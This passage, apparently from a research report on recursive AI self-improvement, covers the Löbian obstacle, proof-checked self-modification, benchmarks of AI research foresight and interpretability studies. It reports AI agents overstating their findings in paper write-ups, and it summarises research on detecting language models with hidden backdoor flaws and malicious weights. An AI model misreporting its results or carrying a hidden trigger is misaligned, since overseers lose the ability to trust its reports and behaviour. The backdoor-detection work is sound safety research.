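This is the *Löbian obstacle*. An agent that reasons this way can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as well as it does, or even justify leaving itself running unchanged. *A simple model of the loebstacle* reduces the problem to a row of agents that can each continue, quit or explode. The best outcome is for them to continue forever, but the paper's first result describes a proof-search order in which one agent fails to trust the next.

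Making it easier for an agent to trust its successor can cause the opposite problem. Suppose an agent has to press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when. If the agent can always prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, it can leave the job to the successor, which can do the same, and the button never gets pressed. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

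### Trusting only weaker successors

A stronger theory can justify trusting a weaker one. If T₀ is basic arithmetic, T₁ can be T₀ plus every statement of the form "if T₀ proves P, then P". T₂ is built from T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. The fifth successor uses T₀ and can't approve any successor by this method. Each version can also prove less than the one that built it, which is at odds with the aim of self-improvement.

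In practice the loss may be small. The same rule defines Tₙ for any n, and a trillion takes only 13 digits to write, so a designer could start with a theory that allows a trillion successors. The statements lost at each step are mostly about the reliability of theories, and an engineer proving that a new routine gives the same answers as an old one would rarely need them. The more serious restriction is that no version can approve a successor that adopts axioms its predecessors couldn't justify, although mathematicians occasionally adopt such axioms.

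### Foreseeing the result but not the moves

The obstacle arises because the agent has to judge its successor without knowing what the successor will do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this kind of reasoning *Vingean reflection*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. They argue that an agent could not predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, because if it could, it would already be as smart.

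Chess is the standard example. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't predict every move, but they had good reason to expect it to play well. According to *Vingean reflection*, they could infer from how it searched possible lines of play that it was trying to win and was good at it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that as a program improves, we become surer of the final result but less sure of the next move.

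A spectator who knows two players' ratings can predict who will probably win without foreseeing a single move. As the gap between the ratings widens, the prediction becomes more reliable, even though the stronger player's ideas become harder to follow. This weakens the argument that a designer's understanding has to grow as fast as the successor's complexity.

But Deep Blue's programmers had two advantages that the designer of a language model lacks. They had written the search and the rules for scoring positions, so they knew what the program was designed to optimize. Chess also has a definite result, and little else about the game mattered. A language model's aims depend on the weights that training produced, and a successor can do well at its main task while causing harm elsewhere. Its designer still needs some understanding of how it chooses its actions, even if far less than predicting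 them would require.

Fallenstein and Soares studied agents that use formal proof because a single proof can cover every possible action, including actions nobody has thought of. Expected utility maximization, the usual theory of rational choice, doesn't represent an agent's limited knowledge of a smarter successor. They doubted that real agents would rely entirely on proof. So the Löbian obstacle is a result about a simplified model of abstract reasoning, and an agent that accepts other kinds of evidence may never face it.

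### Ways round the obstacle

*escaping the loebian obstacle* argues that the agent already has the trust it needs, because an agent has no reason to act on proofs in T unless it believes, outside T, that T is reliable. It can extend that belief to proofs in T from any source, including its successor, which is roughly how mathematicians treat each other's proofs. But the successor will also act on the outside belief, so to approve the successor's decisions, the agent has to trust T together with that belief. If we write that combination down as a larger theory, the obstacle returns for the larger theory.

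A commenter on *seeking collaborators* suggests instead assuming a fixed top level in the learning algorithm, general enough for the AI underneath to become very powerful. The AI would then never have to approve a new top level. This gives up full self-improvement, and how much is lost depends on how much the fixed level limits the rest of the system.

A third approach replaces proof with probability. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* had listed uncertainty about logical facts as a research problem alongside Vingean reflection. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm that gives every mathematical statement a probability and revises it as the calculation continues. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market. No trader with an efficient strategy and a limit on possible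 losses can make unlimited profits against them. The algorithm therefore learns patterns in mathematics that such a trader could exploit, often before it can prove them.

It also learns to trust its later self. Roughly, for a statement P,

Prob_now(P, given that Prob_later(P) > 0.9) ≳ 0.9

where ≳ means "at least about". This is a probabilistic version of the trust that Löb's theorem rules out. It gives up a good deal in exchange. The guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The later self is also the same algorithm after more calculation, so the result doesn't cover a successor with a new design.

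*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines approximate trust, where an agent is slightly wrong about which action its future self will find best. It shows that this error passes into the final result without growing. If the same held across a series of successors, an error of 0.1% from each of 50 versions would add up to 5%. If each version doubled the error it inherited, 0.1% would exceed 100% after ten versions. The derivation doesn't guarantee that an agent will approve its successor. The error remains an obstacle unless it shrinks towards zero as the agent learns.

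A designer can also accept a small risk of failure with each version. If each version is 10% better than the last, a thousandfold improvement takes 73 versions. With a 1% chance of a serious mistake in each, the chance of avoiding one throughout is 48%. With a 0.1% chance in each, it is 93%. But if an AI makes a billion separate changes to itself, even a one-in-a-billion risk for each change leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding a mistake. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and can't be undone, but a developer who keeps a working copy of each version can undo many of them.

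Tests can support a claim of 99.9% reliability but not much more. If a successor passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its designer can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion with the same confidence takes 3 billion tests, and all of them must resemble the situations the successor will face.

### A new theory at every step

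A Gödel machine can replace its axioms only with statements that follow from the original ones, so it never gets beyond what those axioms imply. In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) propose dropping the proof requirement and moving through a series of theories, where each successor can settle a question the previous one couldn't.

Suppose the system can't prove a statement x, but finds that x is true exactly when two other statements, b₁ and b₂, are both true. If the old theory can't settle x, it also can't settle at least one of b₁ and b₂, because settling both would settle x. For each statement left open, the system builds two candidate successors, one that adopts the statement as an axiom and one that adopts its negation, and chooses among them by some other means. By Gödel's theorem, every successor that meets the theorem's conditions also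 has statements it can't settle, so the series of successors never has to end.

The basic logic is sound, and Hegelich and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They prove that the old theory has no general method for telling an unanswerable question from one that needs more work, so some candidates will contradict themselves. They also say their theorem shows that the series can continue but doesn't show that its members get better.

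Even a consistent candidate can be wrong. If T is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem, adding the false axiom "T is inconsistent" to T produces another consistent theory. A successor that used this theory would conclude that a program searching for a contradiction in T would eventually stop, and it might wait forever for the program to do so. If a system leaves open ten independent questions about whether certain programs stop, there are 1,024 consistent ways to answer them, and only one is entirely correct.

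The hard part is therefore choosing among candidates. Hegelich and colleagues leave that choice to further reasoning, consistency checks and evaluation in practice. Today's developers do much the same without changing the underlying logic. Hegelich and colleagues also want the system to be able to change its own goals. A Gödel machine may do so only if it can prove that the new goals are better by the standard of the old ones. Without a rule like this, a successor could count as an improvement merely because it had adopted easier goals.

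Another of their theorems shows that a fixed program with a fixed starting point can't keep producing theories that each add information no shorter description could capture. Like Mahoney's result, it concerns description length, which is a poor measure of ability. The proposal is right that a self-improver has to take some steps without proof to go beyond its first axioms, but it doesn't explain how to choose those steps well.

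### Cheap proofs about code

Proving even ordinary software correct was long impractical, because experts had to write out every detail in a form a computer could check. Language models can now do much of that work, and have produced machine-checked proofs of major research results. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote a proof, because a small program called a *kernel* checks every step.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), the computer scientist Nada Amin applies this to programs that modify themselves. A proposed change can come from any source, including a language model, but it must come with evidence. A gate checks the evidence and admits or rejects the change.

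Amin's example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The programs it runs can change how it works. To pass the gate, a change needs a proof, written in the proof-checking language Lean, that it preserves what the interpreter did before. One change that passes lets a number act as a function that multiplies, so (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists for it.

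A proof like Amin's gives perfect foresight about side effects within its scope, because it rules them out. In the directed-step model, a designer who understands little of the system can tolerate only small side effects. With such a proof, even someone who understands very little of the system can add to it safely, though the proof doesn't show that the addition is useful.

The gate also avoids the Löbian obstacle in most cases. The agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model has to approve all of its successor's future actions in advance. A gate that stays in place can check each proof as it arrives, and once T has proved a particular P, it doesn't need the general statement that whatever T proves is true. In Amin's design, a program can change the gate's rules only if another gate one level up approves, so the question of what to trust at the top remains.

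A self-improver could use such proofs on much of the software that trains and runs its successor. It could prove that a faster routine always gives the same output as the slow one, which is a stronger guarantee than the 974 tests in Willison's example. It could also prove that an agent's permissions don't include access to certain files. But a proof guarantees only the stated requirement, which may leave out part of what the software should do. For example, a routine that always returns an empty list satisfies the requirement that its output be sorted.

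The statement "this trained model is better" is much harder to state precisely. "Its loss on this file is below 1.9" has an exact meaning, but running the model settles it, so a proof adds nothing. "Its loss will be lower on what people write next year" depends on the world, and a proof would need axioms about what people will write. "It takes fewer liberties with unclear requests" is closer to what a designer might want to know, but nobody has defined it precisely enough to prove, so better theorem-proving wouldn't help.

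### Slower, or only less certain?

These results mean that no self-improver can be certain its successor is better, but they slow down only a self-improver that requires that certainty. AI companies have improved their models year after year without proving that any new model was better. Gödel's and Löb's theorems also apply equally to simple and complicated theories, so they don't become more restrictive as a system grows. Proofs may take longer to find for larger programs, but a designer who can't find one can test the program instead.

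The lack of certainty can still slow a careful developer down. Suppose two companies find the same 20 changes, each of which makes a system 10% more capable. One accepts all of them on the basis of tests. The other demands stronger evidence and can get it for only half. The first ends up with a system 6.7 times as capable as its original, and the second with one 2.6 times as capable. The first has also accepted ten changes whose side effects it understands less well, and it may have accepted harmful changes that the second would have rejected. The second company could narrow the gap by getting better at judging which unproved changes are safe. Neither theorem limits how good it can get at that, except by ruling out certainty.

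## Measure foresight about experiments

A self-improving AI has to make many changes that it can't prove are good, so its progress depends on how well it judges them beforehand. Since 2025, several teams have measured this skill by having AI systems predict the results of experiments and comparing the predictions with what happened. Others have given AI agents whole research projects, where good foresight should lead to good choices about what to try next.

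### Choosing the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether language models can tell which of two research ideas will work better. Each question gives a research goal, such as getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training, and two methods for reaching it. The correct answer is the method that won on more of the benchmarks, or standard tests, in a published paper. The team used a language model to extract the questions from conference papers, and people checked the 1,585 pairs of ideas in the test set. Each pair included an idea published after 1 June 2024, when the training data of the team's main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, ended.

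Without special training, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, even when it could consult summaries of earlier papers. Other leading models of the time did about as badly. After the team trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 pairs of older ideas, its score rose to 77%. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 gained more because it reasons better and knows more recent AI research.

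The untuned models' scores are hard to interpret. The team asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and marked a model wrong if its answer changed. A model that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25%, while one that consistently applied an irrelevant rule would score about 50%. GPT-4.1's 51.9% could reflect either consistent answers with no foresight, or some foresight with answers that often changed with the order of the ideas.

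For comparison, 25 experts on language models judged 45 of the pairs. Five experts considered each pair, for about nine minutes each, and the majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%). The tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). When the team counted only the most accurate expert on each topic, the human score rose to 60%, two pairs behind the system. The experts clearly found the task hard, but the size of the system's lead is uncertain because a score from 45 pairs has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

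The system scored 63.6% in a further test based on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had tried. That score is probably a better guide to its usefulness in a laboratory, because papers mostly report ideas that worked. At that accuracy, the filter would cut the experiments needed per success from 10 to about 6, instead of to 3.7.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Srujan Mule and colleagues showed that a much smaller model can learn the task. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and kept 869 for testing. They also required a model to give the same answer in both orders, so chance was 25%. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, scored no better than chance before tuning and 77.1% afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-5, with no special training for the task, scored 61.1%.

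The main test covered the same field and years as the training pairs. The small tuned model lost its lead on 705 pairs from other fields, all taken from papers of 2024 or later, where it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. The best of the team's other trained models reached 49.1% on those pairs and 67.5% on Wen's questions. That model had also learned to give shallow reasons for its choices, such as preferring an idea for being more recent when neither description had a date.

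### Predicting results in other sciences

Predicting the results of experiments in the natural sciences is a useful check on whether this kind of foresight is general. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) has 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. A model reads how the researchers set up an experiment and what they measured, then predicts the result. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%. Human experts, each answering questions in their own subfield, scored about 20%.

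The models and experts differed much more in how well they could predict their own accuracy. Both groups rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their stated confidence was just as uninformative. Yet the models did better on the questions the experts had rated as predictable, so some questions were easier for the models, but their own ratings didn't identify which ones.

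This matters because a designer saves time by skipping experiments whose results it already knows. An expert who is right 80% of the time on a recognizable group of questions can skip some of those experiments at modest risk. A model that is right 20% of the time on every group can't safely skip any. The models were also poor at choosing background facts to work from. Facts selected by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points, but facts the models supplied themselves usually lowered it.

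A model's confidence is sometimes a better guide to its accuracy than this. Zheng and colleagues found that more confident predictions about machine-learning programs were more often right. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found both patterns in one benchmark, CUSP. The benchmark is built from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI. The paper tested six models on advances that came after each model's training data ended.

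When asked which of four approaches would lead to an advance, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and its confidence closely matched its accuracy. But it was overconfident and right only 49% of the time when asked whether a particular result would appear by a given date. No model scored above 53% on these questions, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

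The low scores on the second kind of question are partly due to how the team built the test. The team started from findings that did appear, so about 43% of the answers were "yes". One question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain type of drug strengthened opioid pain relief in mice without worsening the side effects. GPT-5.4 answered no, reasoning that such a narrow finding was unlikely to appear by then. That was a sensible forecast, since most narrow findings don't appear by a given date.

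Still, the questions contained usable clues. People who saw the same background material as GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 73% right on a sample of questions about advances in AI, while GPT-4o got 52.5%. But the people answered after the events had happened. Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognized, but some may have half-remembered the results.

The models also expected advances to come later than they did, and GPT-5.4's forecasts were late by a median of 6.5 months. Part of that error comes from the test too, because it included only advances that had happened by March 2026. A forecaster who gave each advance a reasonable chance of taking until 2028 would look too cautious on all of them.

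### Judging proposals that nobody has tried

A self-improver also has to choose between projects that no benchmark can score, such as different ways of checking whether its successor is safe. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them. Models had to pick the proposal in each pair that a researcher had preferred.

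Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher. The other models were no better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the best at long tasks. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance.

Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more time to reason. It also did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that addressed different questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, although the instructions warned against this. Part of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers may therefore come from misapplying the marking scheme rather than poor judgement about research.

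### Judgement in real projects

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) includes a test of how well Claude models decide what to do next in the middle of an investigation, which is a more typical research decision than choosing between two finished descriptions. The company searched its researchers' sessions with Claude from early 2026 and found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It showed several Claude models the work up to each of these moments and asked them for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether each model's suggestion was better than what the researcher did next.

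Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so 64% of the time. These figures don't show that Mythos Preview had better judgement than the staff, because they cover only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, it would beat the researchers overall only if they chose badly at least two-thirds of the time.

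Anthropic also gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could achieve if trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells.

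Agents did much worse when they had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and further credits for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as if they were conference submissions, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

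The agents did all the engineering without help, and the directions they proposed were close to those the authors had taken. They made their mistakes later, when they tested their hypotheses on small data sets that they had assembled by hand or made up, and treated the negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the agents' papers and pointed out many of the problems that the authors later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, though they needed to design better experiments.

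So these agents could foresee which directions were promising, but not how much evidence settling a question would take. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, produced nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the submissions. But Kirgis and colleagues published their materials so other experts can check the verdicts.

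Inventing a method that improves a known score is somewhere between these two tasks. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could match SDPO, a recent human invention that they had never seen. SDPO is a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, but the best result, from GPT-5.6 Sol, was only 15% of SDPO's improvement. Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their findings.

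Fable 5 had done better than GPT-5.6 Sol at judging safety proposals, so the two skills may not go together, though one invention is too little evidence to rank the models. Prime Intellect ran speedrun tests, in which agents tune a small training recipe, and found that models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results. But no agent produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful changes all resembled known ones.

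### Trends and snapshots

*SciPredict*, the leaderboard test and the two studies of open-ended research compare models with people or with one another, but don't track one skill across model generations. *TASTE* includes models released over most of a year, but nearly all of them scored close to chance, so it shows no clear trend. The results below allow a comparison over time.

| What the test measures | Earlier result | Later result |
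|---|---|---|
| Picking the better idea, after the same tuning | GPT-3.5: 54% | GPT-4.1: 77% |
| Picking the approach that led to an advance | GPT-4o: 53% | GPT-5.4: 79% |
| Proposing that approach without a list, out of 10 | GPT-4o: 2.2 | GPT-5.4: 3.3 |
| Saying whether a result will appear by a given date | GPT-4o: 52% | GPT-5.4: 49% |
| Improving on a researcher's detour | Claude Opus 4.5: 51% | Claude Mythos Preview: 64% |
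| Completing research tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | March 2026: 23% | October 2026: 46% |

The three comparisons between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 come from CUSP. They give GPT-5.4 an advantage because its training data ended in August 2025, so it had to predict at most seven months ahead, while GPT-4o had to predict up to 29 months ahead. Even so, GPT-5.4 was no better at predicting whether a result would appear. Its proposals were much more specific than GPT-4o's, scoring 6.2 out of 10 compared with 2.9, but only slightly closer to what had worked. Some proposals that differed from what had worked might also have succeeded, since a problem can have more than one solution.

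The last row is OpenAI's estimate for its own agents, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% over the same period. This is the steepest trend in the table, but it measures how well agents carry out work that someone has already chosen. Anthropic saw an even faster rise on a fixed task of this kind, speeding up the code that trains a small model. Its best model made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

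AI systems' ability to carry out research has therefore improved faster than their measured ability to judge it beforehand. The two are hard to separate, because an agent that runs experiments quickly can find out what it failed to foresee. Better measurements may be hard to make. In the METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

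### How a good score can mislead

The simplest way to get a misleading score is for the model to have already seen the answer. In CUSP, GPT-5.4's score for predicting dates rose by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it could search only web material from before its training data ended. The score rose by a further 0.44 when it could search the whole web, including reports of the advances themselves. *SciPredict* avoided this problem by turning web search off.

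Leaks also make progress hard to track, because a forecasting test goes out of date. Wen and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of their comparison because its training data ran to November 2024, after some of the test ideas had appeared. A model from late 2026 may have been trained on text about most of them, so reusing the old questions would partly measure recall. Owen and Bye had the same problem with two newer models, which had already learned about SDPO. Researchers can write new questions for each generation of models, but then they need a way to check that the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

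Another mistake is to treat agreement with experts as proof that a model is right. Nobody has carried out the proposals in *TASTE*, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might have been right. Baig and colleagues found that, at first, researchers agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time. The experts in Wen's study agreed with the majority of their own group 75% of the time, but each expert's own vote counted toward that majority, and five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time.

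Conference reviews have similar problems. In a 2021 experiment, two committees at the AI conference NeurIPS judged the same papers and disagreed on whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. A forecaster can also be right about what researchers will do without knowing what will work. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), a model proposes five ideas in a field and scores points if later papers match them. The benchmark deliberately ignores whether the ideas have scientific value, so a model could do well by proposing fashionable ideas.

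Scores also depend on how many questions are easy. Mule and colleagues grouped their pairs by how far apart the two results were. Their tuned model was right on 71% of the closest pairs and about 85% of the others, so its overall score of 77% partly depends on the share of close pairs. The human figure in *TASTE* reached 77% only after the team had researchers discuss their disagreements, and then kept pairs on which one researcher was confident and saw a large difference in quality. Leaving out close calls is a reasonable way to get reliable answers, but a laboratory has to make close calls in its own decisions.

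Choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal ideas matters little, so a more useful score would weight each pair by how much a wrong choice would matter. It would also count side effects, which Wen's scoring largely ignores. Under that scoring, a method that wins on four benchmarks and does terribly on a fifth counts as the better idea, although a designer might refuse to use it.

### Comparing foresight with difficulty

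Even a perfect test of this kind wouldn't show whether foresight keeps up with complexity. Newer models do better on some fixed sets of questions, but a self-improver has to predict experiments on newer and possibly more complicated systems. To find out whether it keeps up, researchers would need to test several generations of forecasters on experiments from several generations of systems. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

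| Forecaster | Experiments on system 1 | Experiments on system 2 | Experiments on system 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 70% | 64% | 58% |
| Version 2 | 76% | 70% | 64% |
| Version 3 | 82% | 76% | 70% |

The scores down a column show how much the forecasters improve, and the scores along a row show how much harder the systems become to predict. These roughly correspond to m and β, which determine whether gains compound. The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows how well each version predicts experiments on its own generation's system. Here it stays at 70%, so foresight is just keeping up with the systems' complexity. If version 3 scored 65% on system 3, foresight would be falling behind, even though version 3 would still be the best forecaster in every column.

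The benchmarks so far fill in parts of single columns. Mule's tuned model provides some evidence about a row, since it fell from 77% to 46% on newer questions from other fields. But that drop mixes a change of subject with a change of date, and neither is the same as a change in complexity. OpenAI's figures come closest to a diagonal. Its agents had a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours in October, compared with 23% on tasks of two to four hours in March. If the length of a typical task had doubled in those seven months, the agents would still have succeeded more often.

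That comparison is about completing tasks rather than predicting results, and a long task isn't necessarily complex. The researchers also choose the agents' tasks, and they may have become better at choosing suitable ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that they also assigned longer and more complex tasks over the year.

An AI company could fill in the whole table from its own records. It has the results of thousands of experiments on each generation of its models, including unpublished failures. It could withhold some of those results from its models' training data and have old and new models predict them. For new experiments, it could record each model's prediction before the run starts. The company would also need to ask the models what else each change would alter, because a model could keep pace in predicting training efficiency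 while falling behind in predicting side effects.

The company should report how many experiments each version needs to find an improvement of a given size, as well as how accurate its forecasts are. Even if accuracy stays the same, a version needs more experiments per success as good ideas get rarer.

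## Measure how well models understand models

A self-improving AI has to know something about what training puts into the weights to foresee the side effects of a change. A stronger model should be better at finding this out, but there is also more to find out if each successor is harder to understand than the last. Researchers have measured both effects, though seldom in the same experiment.

### GPT-4 on the neurons of GPT-2

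*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. A neuron is a unit in a network that produces a number, its activation, for each piece of text. GPT-4 read the passages that activated a neuron most strongly and wrote a short description of what they had in common. Another copy of GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activations. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 meant a perfect match and 0 meant the description was useless.

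OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Most scored poorly, and only about 0.3% (more than 1,000) scored at least 0.8. OpenAI still expected the approach to keep pace with AI development, because future models would write better explanations.

The team also varied the size of each model. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that scores rise slowly as the explaining model grows but "plummet" as the explained model grows. On this measure, models became harder to explain faster than they became better at explaining.

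Part of the problem was trying to explain individual neurons. One neuron often responds to several unrelated ideas, so no short description fits it. The team therefore searched for *directions*, or weighted combinations of neurons, that were easier to describe. In one layer of GPT-2, these directions scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for single neurons. The explainer and the explained model were unchanged, so the improvement came entirely from dividing the network differently. However, the team had searched for directions that scored well, and those may leave out much of what the layer does.

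### Cheaper explanations and unreliable scores

Researchers now often use *sparse autoencoders*, which split a model's internal activity into many *features*, each active on only a few inputs. The research group EleutherAI estimated that its method could explain 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. A self-improving AI could therefore describe far more of its successor for the same money, but the descriptions also have to be accurate.

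*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons by looking for text that should have activated a neuron according to the explanation but didn't, and by altering neurons to see whether the model's behaviour changed as the explanation implied. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and altering the neurons had little or no effect of the kind they implied.

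Comparing scores from different years is also risky. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to choices about how to run the pipeline. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports shortcuts in the structure of the test data. A higher score may therefore reflect a new procedure instead of a better explainer.

Larger models don't always become harder to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* compared nine image models and found that scale made no difference to how well people could interpret them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) trained language models with a built-in module of human-readable concepts. All four of its interpretability measures improved over a thousandfold increase in computing power, with a small and roughly fixed loss in performance. A self-improver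 could choose such a design to slow the growth in what it has to work out, although a readable module doesn't guarantee that anyone can foresee the whole model's behaviour.

### Reading weights directly

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could identify which video game a small network played from its 17,253 weights. Astra also raised a small Qwen language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of that model's weights.

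In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) thought a good human researcher could have done all of this. The game networks' inputs had labels, so a simple heatmap of the first layer shows where the player and the moving objects are. The Qwen model was already better at mathematics than its score suggested, but it got stuck in loops on long answers.

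Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, spent three days testing the claims and found that reading ability had improved quickly. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, identified 28 of 29 networks correctly. But how much Astra understood depended on what it was reading:

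| What Astra examined | What it worked out | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| A game network that Astra had written | A program that chose the same move in all 49,189 positions tested | Nothing that the test could detect |
| Networks trained on three new games | Where things were on the board | Most of the rules, such as which action hits a target |
| Two language models, one with a hidden flaw from training | Which one had the flaw, in 10 of 10 runs | What set the flaw off and what it did |
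| Two sets of add-on weights, one malicious | Which one was malicious, in 23 of 32 cases | What the malicious one did |

Astra could use software to analyse the weights only in the first case. Guessing would get at least 23 of 32 right only about 1% of the time, so Astra was doing better than chance. But when the team added the flaw in a short extra stage of training, Astra found the flawed model in only 7 of 10 runs, a result that guessing would match or beat 17% of the time.

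Astra's reasons were shallow even when its answer was right. The flaw made the model write gibberish whenever it saw a certain keyword. Astra found that the flawed model had learned something about a few rare tokens and identified them as the keyword, though they had probably come from the gibberish.

The network that Astra understood completely had 815 working weights and implemented a program that Astra had designed. Training doesn't produce networks this orderly. The flawed language models had 190 million weights, about 15,000 times fewer than Kimi K3, and Astra could identify which one looked odd but explain little else about them. Models have improved very quickly at explaining simple networks like the first, but nobody has shown similar progress with trained language models.

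### Whether models know themselves better

Introspection might be an easier way for a self-improving AI to understand itself. No outside observer has the same access to a model's internal activity, and researchers have tested whether models can use that access.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts two results. In *Looking Inward* (2025), Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model still predicted itself better than the second model did. For example, Llama 3 70B was right about itself 49% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, was right about Llama 32% of the time. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

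Song and colleagues found no such advantage. They asked 21 models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models. The two results may be compatible, since Binder's team trained models to predict themselves, while Song's team only asked them questions.

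In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can describe their own internal features. They trained several models to describe the features of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with reference descriptions. Llama 3.1 70B, which is almost nine times as large, scored 64, or 74 when the team first trained a translation between the two models' internal signals.

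They also asked models to predict what would happen if someone replaced part of Qwen3-8B's internal activity while it was completing a sentence. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B gave exactly the right answer 64% of the time, a trained Llama model 54%, and Qwen3-8B without the training 5%.

So a model's similarity to the one it explains can matter more than its strength. Llama 3 8B, an older relative of Llama 3.1 8B, described the newer model's features as well as a copy of the newer model did. A self-improver that makes its successor by training its existing weights further might keep most of this advantage. One that starts again with a new design could lose much of it, and might have to learn to understand its successor as it would an unfamiliar model.

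#### Forecasting success

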